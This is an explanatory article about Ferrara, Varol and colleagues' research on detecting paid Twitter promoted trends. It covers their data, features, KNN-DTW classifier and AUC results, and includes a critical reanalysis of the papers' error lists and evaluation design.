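# Detecting Promoted Social Media Campaigns: Emilio Ferrara and Colleagues on Telling Paid Twitter Trends from Organic Ones

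## The problem, the two papers and the labelled data

Promoted campaign detection is a problem in the computational study of social media, in which a program has to decide from people's posts about a topic whether it became popular by itself or because somebody paid for or organised its popularity. Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California and Onur Varol, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini of Indiana University worked on a narrow version of the problem. They tried to tell topics that advertisers had paid Twitter (now X) to display among its trends from topics that got there without payment. They described the work in a four-page paper, *Detection of Promoted Social Media Campaigns* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2016), and gave the full account a year later in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017). They found that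 a program can separate the two kinds of topic very well once a topic has been trending for some hours. The task is harder at the moment a topic starts to trend, and the two papers report widely different figures for that moment.

### Organic and promoted trends

A hashtag is a keyword with a # in front of it, which people put in their tweets (posts on Twitter) to mark the topic. When a hashtag suddenly becomes popular, Twitter may add it to a public list of trends. When users suspected Twitter of blocking #wikileaks from this list, the company explained that an algorithm looks for topics people are discussing more now than before, so popularity alone is not enough. Twitter described the algorithm only in such general terms. A hashtag that reached the list this way is an organic trend, meaning only that nobody paid Twitter for the place.

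Advertisers could buy a place on the same list. According to Twitter's 2014 help page *What are Promoted Trends?*, a promoted trend appeared at the top, carried the word "Promoted", and otherwise worked like any other trend for people who clicked on it. Each placement lasted 24 hours. The price was $200,000 a day in 2013, up from $80,000 in 2010, according to Rappler's *Twitter ups promoted trend price tag to $200-K a day*.

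Varol and colleagues plot promoted and organic hashtags whose hourly tweet counts rise and fall in much the same way. A paid placement might be expected to produce a more abrupt rise, because it is a push from outside. Researchers who study bursts of attention distinguish exogenous bursts, which an outside push sets off and which rise abruptly, from endogenous bursts, which build up gradually as people pass something on. Varol and colleagues picked these examples for their similarity, so the plots show that the volume curve can be misleading, but not how often it is.

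There are reasons to expect promoted hashtags to resemble organic ones both before and after the purchase. Ordinary people may have been using a hashtag for their own purposes before anybody paid to promote it, and in that period it need not differ from other hashtags on the same subject. After the purchase, people who noticed the hashtag because of the advertisement may go on talking for the same reasons people continue any conversation. Twitter studied 35 promoted trends from 2012 and 2013 and found that mentions of the advertiser's brand rose by 73% on the day of the promotion and were still up 20% three weeks later. Twitter was selling the promotions, so it had an interest in the result, and it counted mentions of brands, not uses of hashtags. Still, the finding is consistent with the idea that a promoted trend leads to a good deal of unpaid talk.

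Ferrara (2015) illustrated the difficulty with a quiz in *The Rise of Social Bots*, a set of lecture slides. He asked which of two hashtags about the same brand of phone, #GalaxyS4 or #GalaxyFamily, was the advertisement. The correct answer was #GalaxyFamily.

### Advertising as a stand-in for hidden campaigns

The authors were concerned about campaigns whose organisers conceal themselves. The main example is astroturfing, a centrally run campaign disguised as spontaneous grassroots support; others are terrorist propaganda and the manipulation of share prices. The authors acknowledge that nobody needed a detector for promoted trends themselves, since Twitter marked every one of them.

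Building a detector for hidden campaigns requires many examples for which the right answer is already known, and these are scarce because somebody has to work out each answer by hand. In *Social media trending*, a short account for general readers, Ferrara cites the shortage of such labelled collections as part of what makes the problem hard. Twitter labels promoted trends itself, so he and his colleagues used them as a stand-in for the wider class of campaigns. Their program uses only the tweets and the public details of the accounts that posted them, not the "Promoted" label, so it relies on information that would be available even if Twitter disclosed nothing.

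The choice also avoided the problem of defining a campaign, because whether an advertiser paid Twitter on a given day is a factual yes-or-no question. Varol and colleagues divide questions about a campaign into what it spreads, how it spreads it and who is behind it, and they point out that all of these come after the more basic question of whether there is a campaign at all. The word "campaign" is hard to define because it mixes up the content of the messages, the purpose of the source, the means of spreading them and the way users respond.

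Promoted trends stand in for astroturf here, but they lack its concealment. In his slides, Ferrara placed grassroots conversation, advertising and astroturf on a chart with two axes, one running from truthful to misleading content and the other from natural to orchestrated spread. Advertising and astroturf are both orchestrated, which is the reason for using one to learn about the other. But unlike an astroturfer, an advertiser who has openly bought the top of the list has no reason to make the traffic look spontaneous. Ferrara and his colleagues call their study a first step and leave other kinds of campaign to later work.

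That later work was the point of the project that produced the study. Indiana University's web page *Detecting Early Signature of Persuasion in Information Cascades (DESPIC)* describes a project partly funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The project aimed to catch persuasion campaigns while they were still small, before anyone could mistake them for legitimate grassroots topics. In *IU Progress Report May 2013*, Menczer, Flammini and colleagues (2013) told the funders that their system was already collecting trends from Twitter and sorting the genuine from the "engineered". The word "engineered" suggests that they had more than advertising in mind from the start.

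### Two versions of one study

The 2016 paper was a poster paper at the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), held in Cologne from 17 to 20 May 2016, and is on pages 563 to 566 of the proceedings. The publisher's website gives the date as 2021, when the paper went up on the current site. The order of authors is Ferrara, Varol, Menczer, Flammini. In the 2017 article, Varol is first and Ferrara is second, as corresponding author.

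*Early detection of promoted campaigns on social media* reached the journal EPJ Data Science on 18 March 2016, two months before the conference met. The two manuscripts therefore existed at the same time, and the dates suggest that the longer journal article was not a sequel to the conference paper. The journal accepted the article on 22 June 2017, after fifteen months of review, and put it online on 5 July. The authors thank two anonymous referees whose suggestions "greatly improved this paper".

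Reading only one of the two versions can give a wrong idea of the result. Ferrara and colleagues report a score of 95% for early detection in their 2016 abstract. In the 2017 abstract, the early score is 75%, and the score passes 95% only after trending.

### How the authors collected the trends

The details of the data come from the 2017 article. Every ten minutes, the researchers' software fetched Twitter's list of United States trends, which showed any promoted trend at the top and marked it as promoted. A hashtag's trending point is when it first appeared on the list. From this record, the researchers took 75 promoted trends from January to April 2013 and 852 organic trends from 1 to 15 March 2013, for a total of 927 hashtags. Each trended only once during the observation period.

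Ferrara and his colleagues took the tweets from an archive holding a random 10% of all public tweets. They collected every archived tweet that contained one of the hashtags and was posted within two days before or after that hashtag's trending point. This gave them a four-day history of each trend, from which the program computes 487 numerical features, such as the median time between two tweets.

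The dataset has more than eleven organic trends for each promoted one, because Twitter sold at most one promoted place a day while dozens of organic trends came and went. The authors chose not to even out the numbers because they expected hidden campaigns, too, to be a small minority among ordinary conversations. The promoted trends are spread over four months, while the organic ones all come from the same two weeks, which affects how far one can trust the detection scores.

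Most of this collection existed by May 2013, when Menczer and colleagues mentioned a set of 76 promoted and 853 other examples. By then they had gathered over 100 promoted trends and over 20,000 genuine ones, so the organic trends in the published study are a small part of what was available. Ferrara's slides of January 2015 describe a nearly identical set (75 and 850 hashtags) but give different details: the promoted trends end on 15 March, and the tweets come from the complete, unsampled Twitter record. The earlier end date is plausible, since 1 January to 15 March is 74 days, about right for 75 hashtags at one a day. In both accounts, the promoted trends cover a much longer period than the organic ones.

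The averages below, from Varol and colleagues' summary table, show roughly how alike the two classes are. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual hashtags vary around the average.

| Per hashtag | Organic (852) | Promoted (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Retweet ratio | 33% ± 18.6 | 42% ± 13.8 |
| Reply ratio | 20% ± 21.8 | 7.5% ± 7.8 |
| Tweets | 3,692 ± 9,720 | 2,385 ± 6,138 |
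| Different users | 2,828 ± 8,240 | 2,090 ± 5,050 |
| Words per tweet | 12.2 ± 2.74 | 13.5 ± 2.21 |
| Links per tweet | 0.15 ± 0.149 | 0.25 ± 0.176 |

The first two rows show that retweets (one user forwarding another's tweet) make up 42% of the traffic under promoted hashtags and 33% under organic ones, while replies make up 7.5% under promoted hashtags and 20% under organic ones. People seem to share promoted material more and discuss it less, roughly as one would expect of advertising.

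The large standard deviations make either figure unreliable on its own. An organic hashtag with a retweet ratio of 42% would be only half a standard deviation above the organic average, so there must be many like it. For replies among organic trends, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which means that a minority of hashtags with many replies raises the average while many others get few. Classifying every trend with few replies as paid would catch most of the promoted trends, but also many organic ones. Telling the two classes apart, if it is possible, will require combining several features or tracking how features change over time.

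The labels come from Twitter's own marking, so they should be almost beyond dispute, but the 2017 article has probably swapped its two lists of misclassified trends. It lists #GalaxyFamily, #GetHappy and #MakeBoringBrilliant as organic trends that the program mistook for promoted ones, while Ferrara's slides give all three as promoted. The article's list of promoted trends mistaken for organic includes #20singersthatilike and #mentionsomeonecuteandbeautiful, and it is hard to imagine an advertiser spending $200,000 on either. The slip would have been easy to make, because the data set that Varol and colleagues released with the article codes organic trends as 1 and promoted trends as 0, the reverse of what one would expect in a detector of promotion. A swap would not affect the size of the classes, but it would change which of the program's errors were false alarms and which were misses.

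### Classification, scores and AUC

The program, a classifier, has to label each hashtag as promoted or organic. The researchers first give it hashtags with known labels, then test it on others whose labels they withhold. It gives each test hashtag a score, which is higher the more the hashtag resembles the promoted trends among the examples. One then has to choose a threshold and call every hashtag that scores above it promoted. A lower threshold catches more of the promoted trends but also wrongly flags more organic ones.

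To judge the scores without settling on a threshold, the authors use a measure called AUC, the "area under the curve". The curve in question plots, for every possible threshold, the share of promoted trends caught against the share of organic trends wrongly flagged. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one promoted and one organic trend at random, and write s₁ for the score of the first and s₀ for the score of the second. Then

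AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where P stands for probability. This is the chance that the promoted trend gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 50%. A classifier that ranked every promoted trend above every organic one would reach 100%. At 75%, the promoted trend comes out ahead in three pairs out of four.

Accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of verdicts that are right, and it is nearly useless here. A program that called all 927 hashtags organic would be right 92% of the time but would never find an advertisement. Its AUC would be only 50%. In the 2013 progress report, the project's partners at Lockheed Martin reported an accuracy of 89.4% on a set of 76 promoted and 853 organic examples. If that is plain accuracy over the whole set, calling everything organic would have done slightly better.

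A classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when organic trends far outnumber promoted ones. If, at some threshold, it caught 90% of the promoted trends in this collection and wrongly flagged 10% of the organic ones, it would find about 68 promoted trends and wrongly flag about 85 organic ones. Ferrara's statement to general readers that the system reaches "75% accuracy for early detection" calls for the same caution, because the figure is an AUC.

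## How the detector is built

The detector compares a new hashtag's history with those of labeled hashtags and scores the new one by how many of its closest matches are promoted trends. Most of the work is turning tweets into histories that a program can compare. The 2016 abstract by Ferrara and colleagues only outlines this framework and does not name the classifier, so the steps below come from the 2017 article by Varol and colleagues.

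### From tweets to time series

The program divides each hashtag's tweets into six-hour windows. Each window starts 20 minutes after the previous one, so neighbouring windows overlap by five hours and 40 minutes. The program computes every feature for each window, and the successive values of a feature form a time series.

The researchers tried other lengths and steps and chose these because they often gave the best results. A long window helps because a short one holds too few tweets to show how anything is distributed. A promoted hashtag has 2,385 tweets on average over the four days of the collection, so a separate 20-minute slice would hold about eight, and fewer in the quiet period before trending. A six-hour window holds about 150. The drawback is that a change in people's behaviour may take hours to show fully in the series.

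Each full series has 120 points, half before the trending point and half after. The classifier uses 35 consecutive points, which cover 17 hours and 20 minutes of tweets (34 steps of 20 minutes, plus the six hours of one window). The researchers move this stretch along the series to test the classifier at different moments. The delay D is the number of 20-minute steps from the trending point to the end of the stretch. At D = 0 the stretch ends when the hashtag starts to trend, and at D = 40 it ends 13 hours and 20 minutes later.

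### The 487 features

The features fall into five classes.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network and diffusion | 101 | Number of users in the retweet network |
| User | 80 | Median follower count of the accounts tweeting |
| Timing | 25 | Median time between two tweets |
| Content and language | 168 | Average number of words in a tweet |
| Sentiment | 113 | Average happiness score of a tweet |

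The detector computes eight statistics for each of 57 quantities, which produces 456 of its features. The statistics are the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), kurtosis (how much extreme values matter) and entropy (how evenly the values are spread). The mean alone can hide how the values are distributed. If the gaps between six tweets are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 seconds, the mean gap is 12 seconds, although no gap is close to that. The median of 1 and the maximum of 56 reflect the burst of tweets and the pause after it.

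The program computes the network features from three networks, which it builds from the tweets in a window. In the retweet network, the nodes are users, and a link runs from a tweet's author to each person who retweets it. In the mention network, a link runs from the author to each user the tweet mentions. In the hashtag co-occurrence network, the nodes are hashtags, and an undirected link joins two that appear in the same tweet. Links that recur get more weight. The program then measures, among other things, how many links each node has, how dense the network is and whether it splits into separate pieces. If thousands of people retweeted an advertisement straight from a brand's account, the retweet network would look like a star with the brand at its centre, whereas a conversation among friends would produce many small clusters. Ferrara and his colleagues also included networks because they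 had helped an earlier system detect astroturf.

The user features describe both the people who sent the tweets in the window and the people whose tweets others retweeted. For both groups, the program records followers, accounts followed, tweets posted, tweets marked as favourites and list subscriptions. It can therefore distinguish a celebrity's message that obscure accounts pass on from one that started among such accounts. Timing features cover the number of tweets in the window and the gaps between successive tweets, retweets and mentions.

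The content features count words, links, hashtags and mentions, and measure how often tweets use verbs, nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech. None of them tracks a particular word, so the program cannot learn to recognise advertisements by brand names, which would not help it find other campaigns. The sentiment features depend on vocabulary, but only through mood scores. Some of these scores come from a published list that rates 13,915 English words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). Tweets in another language would need different scores.

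The feature set grew over several years. Menczer and colleagues had 224 features in May 2013, covering networks, timing and users. Ferrara listed 423 in five classes in his January 2015 slides. By the 2017 article, the network class had grown from 37 features to 101, while the other four stayed the same size.

### Choosing a few features

With 487 features and only 75 promoted trends, some features are bound to separate the two classes by luck. Others largely duplicate one another. Just before the trending point, for instance, the size of the hashtag co-occurrence network has a correlation of 0.75 with the size of its largest connected piece. The researchers therefore let the classifier use only a few features, which they choose by a simple procedure:

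1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add each remaining feature to the set in turn, train the classifier on the enlarged set and measure its AUC.
3. Keep the feature that gives the highest AUC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUC rises by less than 0.05 from one round to the next.

Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because it adds the best next feature in each round and never removes one. Choosing ten features this way takes 4,825 trials, while the 487 features have far too many possible subsets to try them all. However, the procedure can miss two features that are useful only in combination.

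Flammini, Menczer and colleagues (2013) described a cruder, earlier version in *IU Progress Report November 2013*. It evaluated each feature independently and kept the highest-ranked ones, which can include many near-duplicates. The 2017 procedure mostly avoids near-duplicates because a feature adds little to the AUC when a similar one is already in the set.

Most experiments stopped with fewer than ten features. This was almost guaranteed, because a classifier that starts at 50%, the level of guessing, can gain five percentage points at most ten times before it reaches 100%. One that ends at 75% can do so only about five times. The article also lists the top ten features for early detection, and that list presumably continues past the point where the rule would have stopped.

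The researchers measure AUC by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the hashtags into ten parts, train the classifier on nine, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Each part contains only seven or eight promoted trends if the division is even. The researchers do not describe holding any hashtags out of feature selection. If the published scores come from the same ten parts used to select the features, they are probably somewhat too high, because the selection favours features that happen to suit those hashtags. Using few features limits this effect but does not remove it, because the researchers picked each one from nearly 500 candidates.

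### Comparing two trends

Comparing every pair of the 927 trends on every feature takes about 209 million comparisons for a single value of D. To reduce the computation, the program first divides each series of 35 points into seven groups of five and replaces each group with its average. The work per comparison grows with the square of the series length, so this step cuts it 25-fold, from 1,225 pairs of points to 49. Varol and colleagues report only a marginal loss of accuracy, which is plausible because the windows behind five neighbouring points overlap heavily.

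The comparison has to allow for differences in speed, because one hashtag may take four hours to peak and another six, though they otherwise follow the same course. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the time axis until two series match as well as possible. The technique comes from speech recognition, where a program must recognise a word whether the speaker says it quickly or slowly. Berndt and Clifford (1994), in *Using Dynamic Time Warping to Find Patterns in Time Series*, applied it to other kinds of data. They used it to find peaks with a double top in some 90 years of hare population records.

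Take two shortened series f and g for the same feature. The program calculates the squared difference between every point of f and every point of g:

M(t,t′) = (f(t) − g(t′))².

It then looks for the cheapest way to pair up the points, starting with the first point of both series and finishing with the last point of both. Write γ(t,t′) for the lowest total cost of pairing the series as far as point t of f and point t′ of g. Then

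γ(t,t′) = M(t,t′) + min{γ(t−1,t′−1), γ(t−1,t′), γ(t,t′−1)}.

The three terms in the braces are the three ways of reaching a pair of points. The program can advance by one point in both series, or advance in only one and reuse the current point of the other. It can never go backwards. The value of γ for the last point of each series is the distance between the series.

A small invented example shows the effect. Let f be (1, 1, 4, 2) and g be (1, 4, 2, 2). Both start at 1, jump to 4 and fall back to 2, but g jumps one step earlier. Comparing them point by point gives a squared distance of 0 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 13. The next table gives the values of γ, with f down the side and g across the top.

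| | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **1** | 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **4** | 9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **2** | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom right corner holds the warped distance, which is 0. A path of zeros leads there from the top left. It pairs both 1s of f with the 1 of g, the 4 of f with the 4 of g, and the 2 of f with both 2s of g.

Warping shifts values in time but does not change their size. The series (10, 10, 40, 20) would still be far from (1, 1, 4, 2), so two hashtags whose tweet counts rise and fall alike do not match on that feature if one has ten times as many tweets. Warping can also erase differences in duration. The series (1, 4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 4, 1) have a warped distance of 0, although the peak lasts twice as long in the second. This could lose information if paid and unpaid attention differ in how long they last. Berndt and Clifford list optional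 limits on how far a match may stretch, but the 2017 recurrence includes none. Ferrara and his colleagues accept some distortion over short periods because the method keeps the longer-term order of events.

### From distances to a score

The last step uses the K-nearest-neighbours method (KNN), which classifies a new case by the known cases most similar to it. The main classifier, KNN-DTW, combines this method with the warped distance. For each selected feature, the program finds the five labelled trends closest to the new one and calculates what share of them is promoted. The new trend's score is the average of these shares over all selected features.

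Suppose the program has selected two features, the median time between tweets and the largest follower count. Three of the five trends closest to the trend being scored in time between tweets are promoted, and one of the five closest in follower count is promoted. The two groups of five may contain different trends. The score is (3/5 + 1/5) / 2 = 0.4. That is high for this collection, where 8% of the trends are promoted, so neighbours picked at random would give an average score of about 0.08.

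The detector treats each feature separately, so a follower count in the thousands has no more influence on the score than a proportion between 0 and 1. Both enter the score only as a share of five neighbours. Treating features separately also greatly reduces the computation needed to select them, because once the program has calculated the distances for every feature, it needs only a new average to test a new combination.

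### The two baselines

Varol and colleagues compare KNN-DTW with two simpler methods. Plain KNN also uses the five nearest neighbours, but it joins the series for all features end to end into one list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between lists. It compares each moment of one trend only with the same moment of another, so it would treat the two invented series above as quite different. It also ignores the order of time, so shuffling the 35 points of every series in the same way would not change any of the distances.

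Plain KNN differs from KNN-DTW in more than warping. It does not shorten the series, and because Ferrara and colleagues ran it on raw values, features with large values can dominate its distances. A difference in score between the two methods would therefore not by itself show that warping was responsible.

The team had worried since 2013 about losing the time order of the data. In a report that May, Menczer and colleagues argued that a standard classifier treats the points of a raw series as if they were independent. They tested a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its accuracy was 64.4% on raw series and 85.0% on series encoded to preserve some of the order. With only the ten best features, it reached 89.3%. These gains explain why the team went on encoding series and discarding features, although accuracy is a poor measure here.

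The code came from Symbolic Aggregate approXimation (SAX), which is also the basis of the other baseline, SAX-VSM. SAX reduces a series to a few averages and replaces each with a letter, from "a" for the lowest values to "e" for the highest. A series that stays low, shoots up and partly falls back might become "aaec". In the 2017 version, every series becomes one word of four letters from an alphabet of five, which allows 625 words. For each feature, the program makes one collection of words from the organic trends and another from the promoted trends. It assigns a new hashtag to the class whose collections contain more of the hashtag's words, and decides ties at random.

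This is a simplified form of the method that Senin and Malinchik, who was on the project's Lockheed Martin team, introduced in *SAX-VSM*. The original method slides a window along each series, turns each stretch into a word and puts all the words of a class into one unordered bag. It weights the words by how distinctive they are. With two classes, a word that occurs in both gets a weight of log(2/2) = 0, so only words that occur in just one class count.

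SAX-VSM discards the exact values because it gives every value within a range the same letter. The original version also rescales each stretch before coding it, which removes the difference between a busy hashtag and a quiet one. Varol and colleagues also say that SAX-VSM ignores long-term order. This is true of the unordered bags of words, but their own version uses a single four-letter word, which preserves the rough sequence of highs and lows.

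Before SAX-VSM became a baseline, it was the team's best classifier in November 2013, according to Flammini and colleagues, and Ferrara still presented it as the main method in January 2015. The 2016 abstract does not name a classifier, so the 2016 and 2017 papers may have used different ones.

### Repeating the work

In July 2017, Varol and colleagues put their data on Zenodo, a public research archive. The download is about 100 megabytes and contains each hashtag's label and trending time, the tweet IDs, and the finished feature series of 120 points. Anyone can use it to repeat the feature selection, warping and scoring at any delay without obtaining the tweets. The file description lists no program code, so readers would have to write the classifier themselves from the article.

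Anyone who wants different windows or new features needs the tweets themselves, not just the finished series. X now charges $0.005 for each post it returns and has no free tier, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026). Customers on this pay-per-use plan are limited to three million posts a month. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that developers previously chose between flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000. The averages in the 2017 article imply a total of about 3.3 million tweets, so the full set would cost around $16,600 and exceed one month's limit. Tweets that users have since deleted are no longer available to buy.

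Before anyone relies on a rerun of early detection, it is worth checking whether the released series dates each window by its start or its end. The article defines each window by its starting time, but the delay D has to refer to the window's end. If the released series used starting times, the point at D = 0 would include six hours of tweets from after the hashtag had trended. Twitter encodes the time of posting in the tweet ID, so this can be checked by counting the IDs that fall within a window and comparing the result with the tweet count in the released series.

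## How early and how well it detects paid trends

The abstracts of the two papers give different results for early detection. Ferrara and colleagues reported an AUC of 95% in 2016, with network diffusion patterns and content as the most useful early signals. In 2017, Varol and colleagues reported an AUC of 75% and found that user features were more informative at first, network and timing features were more helpful later, and content was useful throughout.

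The 2016 abstract doesn't define "early" beyond the phrase "in their early stages". The 2017 article doesn't cite the 2016 paper or explain why its own figure is lower. The 95% could refer to a later moment, another classifier or another set of features, and the abstracts don't show which. For detection at the trending point, 75% is the figure to quote, because the 2017 article defines the moment and describes the method. The results in the body of that article are slightly lower than in its abstract, at above 70% for early detection and around 95% on average after trending.

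### Before and after the trending point

Most of the tweets about a hashtag come after it has started to trend. Varol and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of tweets in the promoted class and 13% in the organic class came before the trending point. For a promoted hashtag of average size, that is about 360 tweets in two days, or 45 in a six-hour window if they were evenly spread. With so few tweets, many of the statistics the program computes will vary a good deal by chance.

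The timing of the advertisement adds to the difficulty. Most promoted hashtags presumably started trending when the paid placement began. If so, the tweets available at D = 0 were all posted before the placement could influence anyone. The classifier is therefore probably picking up something other than the placement's effect, perhaps the kind of subject that advertisers pay for or the accounts that use the hashtag while a campaign is being prepared.

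The classifier was most accurate at D = 20, 6 hours and 40 minutes after the trending point. This may be because each window lasts six hours, so D = 18 is the first delay at which the latest window contains only tweets from after the trending point. By D = 20, more than a quarter of the advertiser's 24 hours has passed, and by D = 40, or 13 hours and 20 minutes, more than half has. Performance dipped at the longest delay. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that promoted trends become harder to distinguish as more users join the conversation.

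Suppose the scores of promoted and organic trends follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the organic trends (85 of them), the classifier would catch about 28 of the 75 promoted trends if its AUC were 75%, and about 64 if its AUC were 95%. The real scores may not follow such curves, but an early warning system with an AUC of 75% would still either miss many promoted trends or raise many false alarms.

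In his post for general readers, Ferrara called the 75% figure "accuracy". Taken literally, that would mean the system misclassified about 232 of the 927 trends. A program that called every trend organic would misclassify only the 75 promoted ones.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Varol and colleagues report that when the trending point was known, KNN-DTW, the main classifier, performed about as well as plain KNN, both before and after trending. SAX-VSM, the baseline that turns each series into a short word, averaged around 80% and was close to guessing for D < 0.

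The authors conclude that encoding the series is crucial to success. These results alone do not support that conclusion, since plain KNN works on the raw series and matches KNN-DTW, while SAX-VSM encodes the series and does worse. A second experiment gives better evidence for encoding. The researchers shifted each hashtag's series by a random amount of time around its trending point to imitate a real search for campaigns, in which nobody knows that point exactly. They drew the shifts from bell curves of different widths and repeated the test at several delays.

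If the researchers drew each shift independently, two trends can move in opposite directions. When each shift has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two shifts has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ at two hours, two trends that originally lined up would typically end up about 2.8 hours apart.

As the shifts grew, the AUC of plain KNN fell significantly, while KNN-DTW and SAX-VSM held up well. The authors credit time warping for the robustness of KNN-DTW, but SAX-VSM was also robust and does no warping. Both methods average the series over long stretches before comparing them. Each average covers 100 minutes in KNN-DTW and nearly three hours in SAX-VSM, so small shifts change the averages little. Repeating the test with plain KNN on the same averages as KNN-DTW would show how much warping contributes.

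The experiment is also easier than a real search for hidden campaigns, because every hashtag in it trended and the shifts are centred on the true trending point. A program monitoring Twitter would also have to handle the many hashtags that never trend.

### Which features help

The next table groups the top ten features at D = 0 and D = 40 by class. The percentages are each class's share of all 487 features. An "originator" is the author of a tweet that others retweet, and a "sender" is anyone who tweets the hashtag.

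| Class | At D = 0 | At D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| User (16%) | Entropy of the number of accounts originators follow; highest number of tweets posted by an originator; median list count of senders; lowest list count of an originator | Highest follower count of an originator |
| Timing (5%) | Median time between tweets; skewness of time between mentions | Number of tweets; mean and median time between tweets; entropy of time between mentions |
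| Network (21%) | Highest number of links in the hashtag network; median number of outgoing links in the mention network | Entropy of links in the hashtag network; kurtosis of links in the mention network |
| Content (34%) | Lowest frequency of adjectives; mean frequency of nouns | Highest proportion of pronouns; entropy of the frequency of pre-determiners (words such as "all" in "all the") |
| Sentiment (23%) | None | Entropy of emoticon scores |

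User features take four of the ten places at the trending point and only one at D = 40. Varol and colleagues suggest that the first people to use a hashtag reveal a lot about its nature, and that later arrivals obscure this signal. Timing features go from two places to four, which the authors attribute to a larger crowd making patterns of group activity visible.

They say the same of network features, but the two lists do not support this, because network features hold two of the ten places in both. A random draw would also be expected to give a class of that size two places. Content features hold two places at each delay, which fits the finding that their usefulness changes little, although a random draw would give them three or four. These counts are only a rough guide, because the selection procedure tends to pass over features that resemble one already chosen, so a large class of similar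 features will get fewer places than its size suggests. The shift from user features to timing has the clearest support.

### The misclassified hashtags

The researchers converted scores into labels using the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged trends that are promoted, with recall, the share of promoted trends that the classifier catches. For D = 40, Varol and colleagues list 13 organic trends that the classifier labelled promoted (false positives) and 16 promoted trends that it labelled organic (false negatives). The figures below are calculated from those lists, assuming they are complete, and were not reported by the researchers. The last column shows how the figures change if the two lists were swapped, for which there is good evidence.

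| | Lists as printed | Lists swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59 of 75 (79%) | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| Precision | 59 of 72 (82%) | 62 of 78 (79%) |
| Accuracy | 898 of 927 (96.9%) | 898 of 927 (96.9%) |

In both cases the classifier makes 29 errors, while a program that labels every trend organic makes 75. The classifier therefore cuts errors by more than half, though the rise in accuracy from 91.9% to 96.9% looks small.

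The authors consider false negatives worse than false positives, because a missed campaign would go unnoticed among the many organic trends, while a person can check the flagged trends and discard the false positives. How much checking this takes depends on how rare campaigns are. Going by the lists as printed, the classifier wrongly flags 1.5% of organic trends. If one trend in a hundred were a campaign, instead of one in twelve as in this dataset, about two thirds of the flagged trends would be false positives.

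The case for a swap does not rest only on Ferrara's slides, which give three of the supposedly organic hashtags as promoted. The organic trends all date from 1 to 15 March 2013, and several hashtags on the "organic" list belong to other months:

- #OneBoston followed the Boston Marathon bombing in April. Twitter put it in the promoted slot free of charge, according to Marketing Dive, and NECN's *One Fund Boston Promoted on Twitter* also describes a donated promoted trend for the victims' fund.
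- #MakeBoringBrilliant was the hashtag of a vitaminwater advertising campaign, which the agency behind it describes in UX Awards' *#makeboringbrilliant* (2014). In early April, Fuse (2013) covered a live-streamed concert under that hashtag with the rapper B.o.B and the singer Santigold, which probably also accounts for #BobSantigoldLive.
- #TimeTo365 accompanied an Office announcement on 29 January, according to Microsoft's *Tech Tuesday Live Twitter Chat with Office #Winchat* (2013).

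The supposedly promoted hashtags, in contrast, include #sxsw and #wbc, which fit the South by Southwest festival and the World Baseball Classic, both held in March 2013. They also include #nyc and #wcw ("woman crush Wednesday", a weekly habit of posting about women one admires), and it is hard to see who would have paid to promote those. Anyone can settle the question with the data Varol and colleagues released, since the index file gives each hashtag's label and trending time.

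Whether the lists were swapped affects one of the article's more striking claims. The authors report that the classifier flagged #madmen and #watchsuitstonight, hashtags for the television series *Mad Men* and *Suits*, which had been promoted on television and radio although nobody had paid Twitter. On this reading, the two false positives show that the classifier recognised promotion outside Twitter. If the lists are swapped, both were paid trends that the classifier missed, and they provide no evidence that it can recognise outside promotion. The broadcast dates suggest a swap, though neither proves when the hashtag trended. *Mad Men* was due to return on 7 April, according to Reality TV World's *Mad Men*, and new episodes of *Suits* were due in January, according to Next TV's *VOD Stunt Has Viewers Trying on USA's 'Suits'*.

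Even with the lists as printed, an alternative to the authors' reading is that the classifier learned how people tweet about brands and entertainment, whether or not anyone is promoting them. Fans of a series may retweet its official account often and reply to one another less, and the average promoted trend differs from the average organic one in the same way. The list of errors also includes a series, #thewalkingdead, and a film, #evildead. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how the classifier scored hashtags about films and series with no advertising behind them.

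This worry would remain after a swap, because the false positives would then include #realestate, #expowest (a trade fair for natural products), #kobalt400 (a motor race named after a brand of tools) and #bnppo13 (a tennis tournament named after a bank). All four would attract commercial talk even if nobody had bought the trend. Other false positives, such as #20singersthatilike and #1dmemories, have no obvious commercial side, so a commercial style could explain only some of the errors.

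### Limits of the evaluation

Varol and colleagues acknowledge that their data depend on Twitter's undisclosed method of choosing trends, and say that the system could be retrained if the method changed. They also say that other kinds of campaign may require different features. They do not discuss the following weaknesses, which are inferred from the study's design.

The most serious problem is that the organic and promoted trends were collected over different periods. The organic trends all come from the same two weeks, with the same news, sports events and television programmes, while the promoted trends are spread over four months. A nearest-neighbour method could therefore use signs of the date to separate the classes. For example, the number of tweets an account has posted normally grows from month to month, and the highest such number among originators is one of the top features at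 D = 0. It is unknown how much this helped the classifier. The team could have checked by drawing organic trends from the whole period, since its software recorded Twitter's list of trends from January to April.

The researchers also did not test the classifier on trends from a later period. Cross-validation mixes the months, so a promoted trend from April can help classify one from February, which would be impossible in live use. It can also put one hashtag from a campaign in the training set and another in the test set. #MakeBoringBrilliant and #BobSantigoldLive probably belong to the same campaign, as do #watchsuitstonight and #whyiwatchsuits. If the lists are swapped, the 75 promoted trends therefore represent fewer than 75 independent campaigns.

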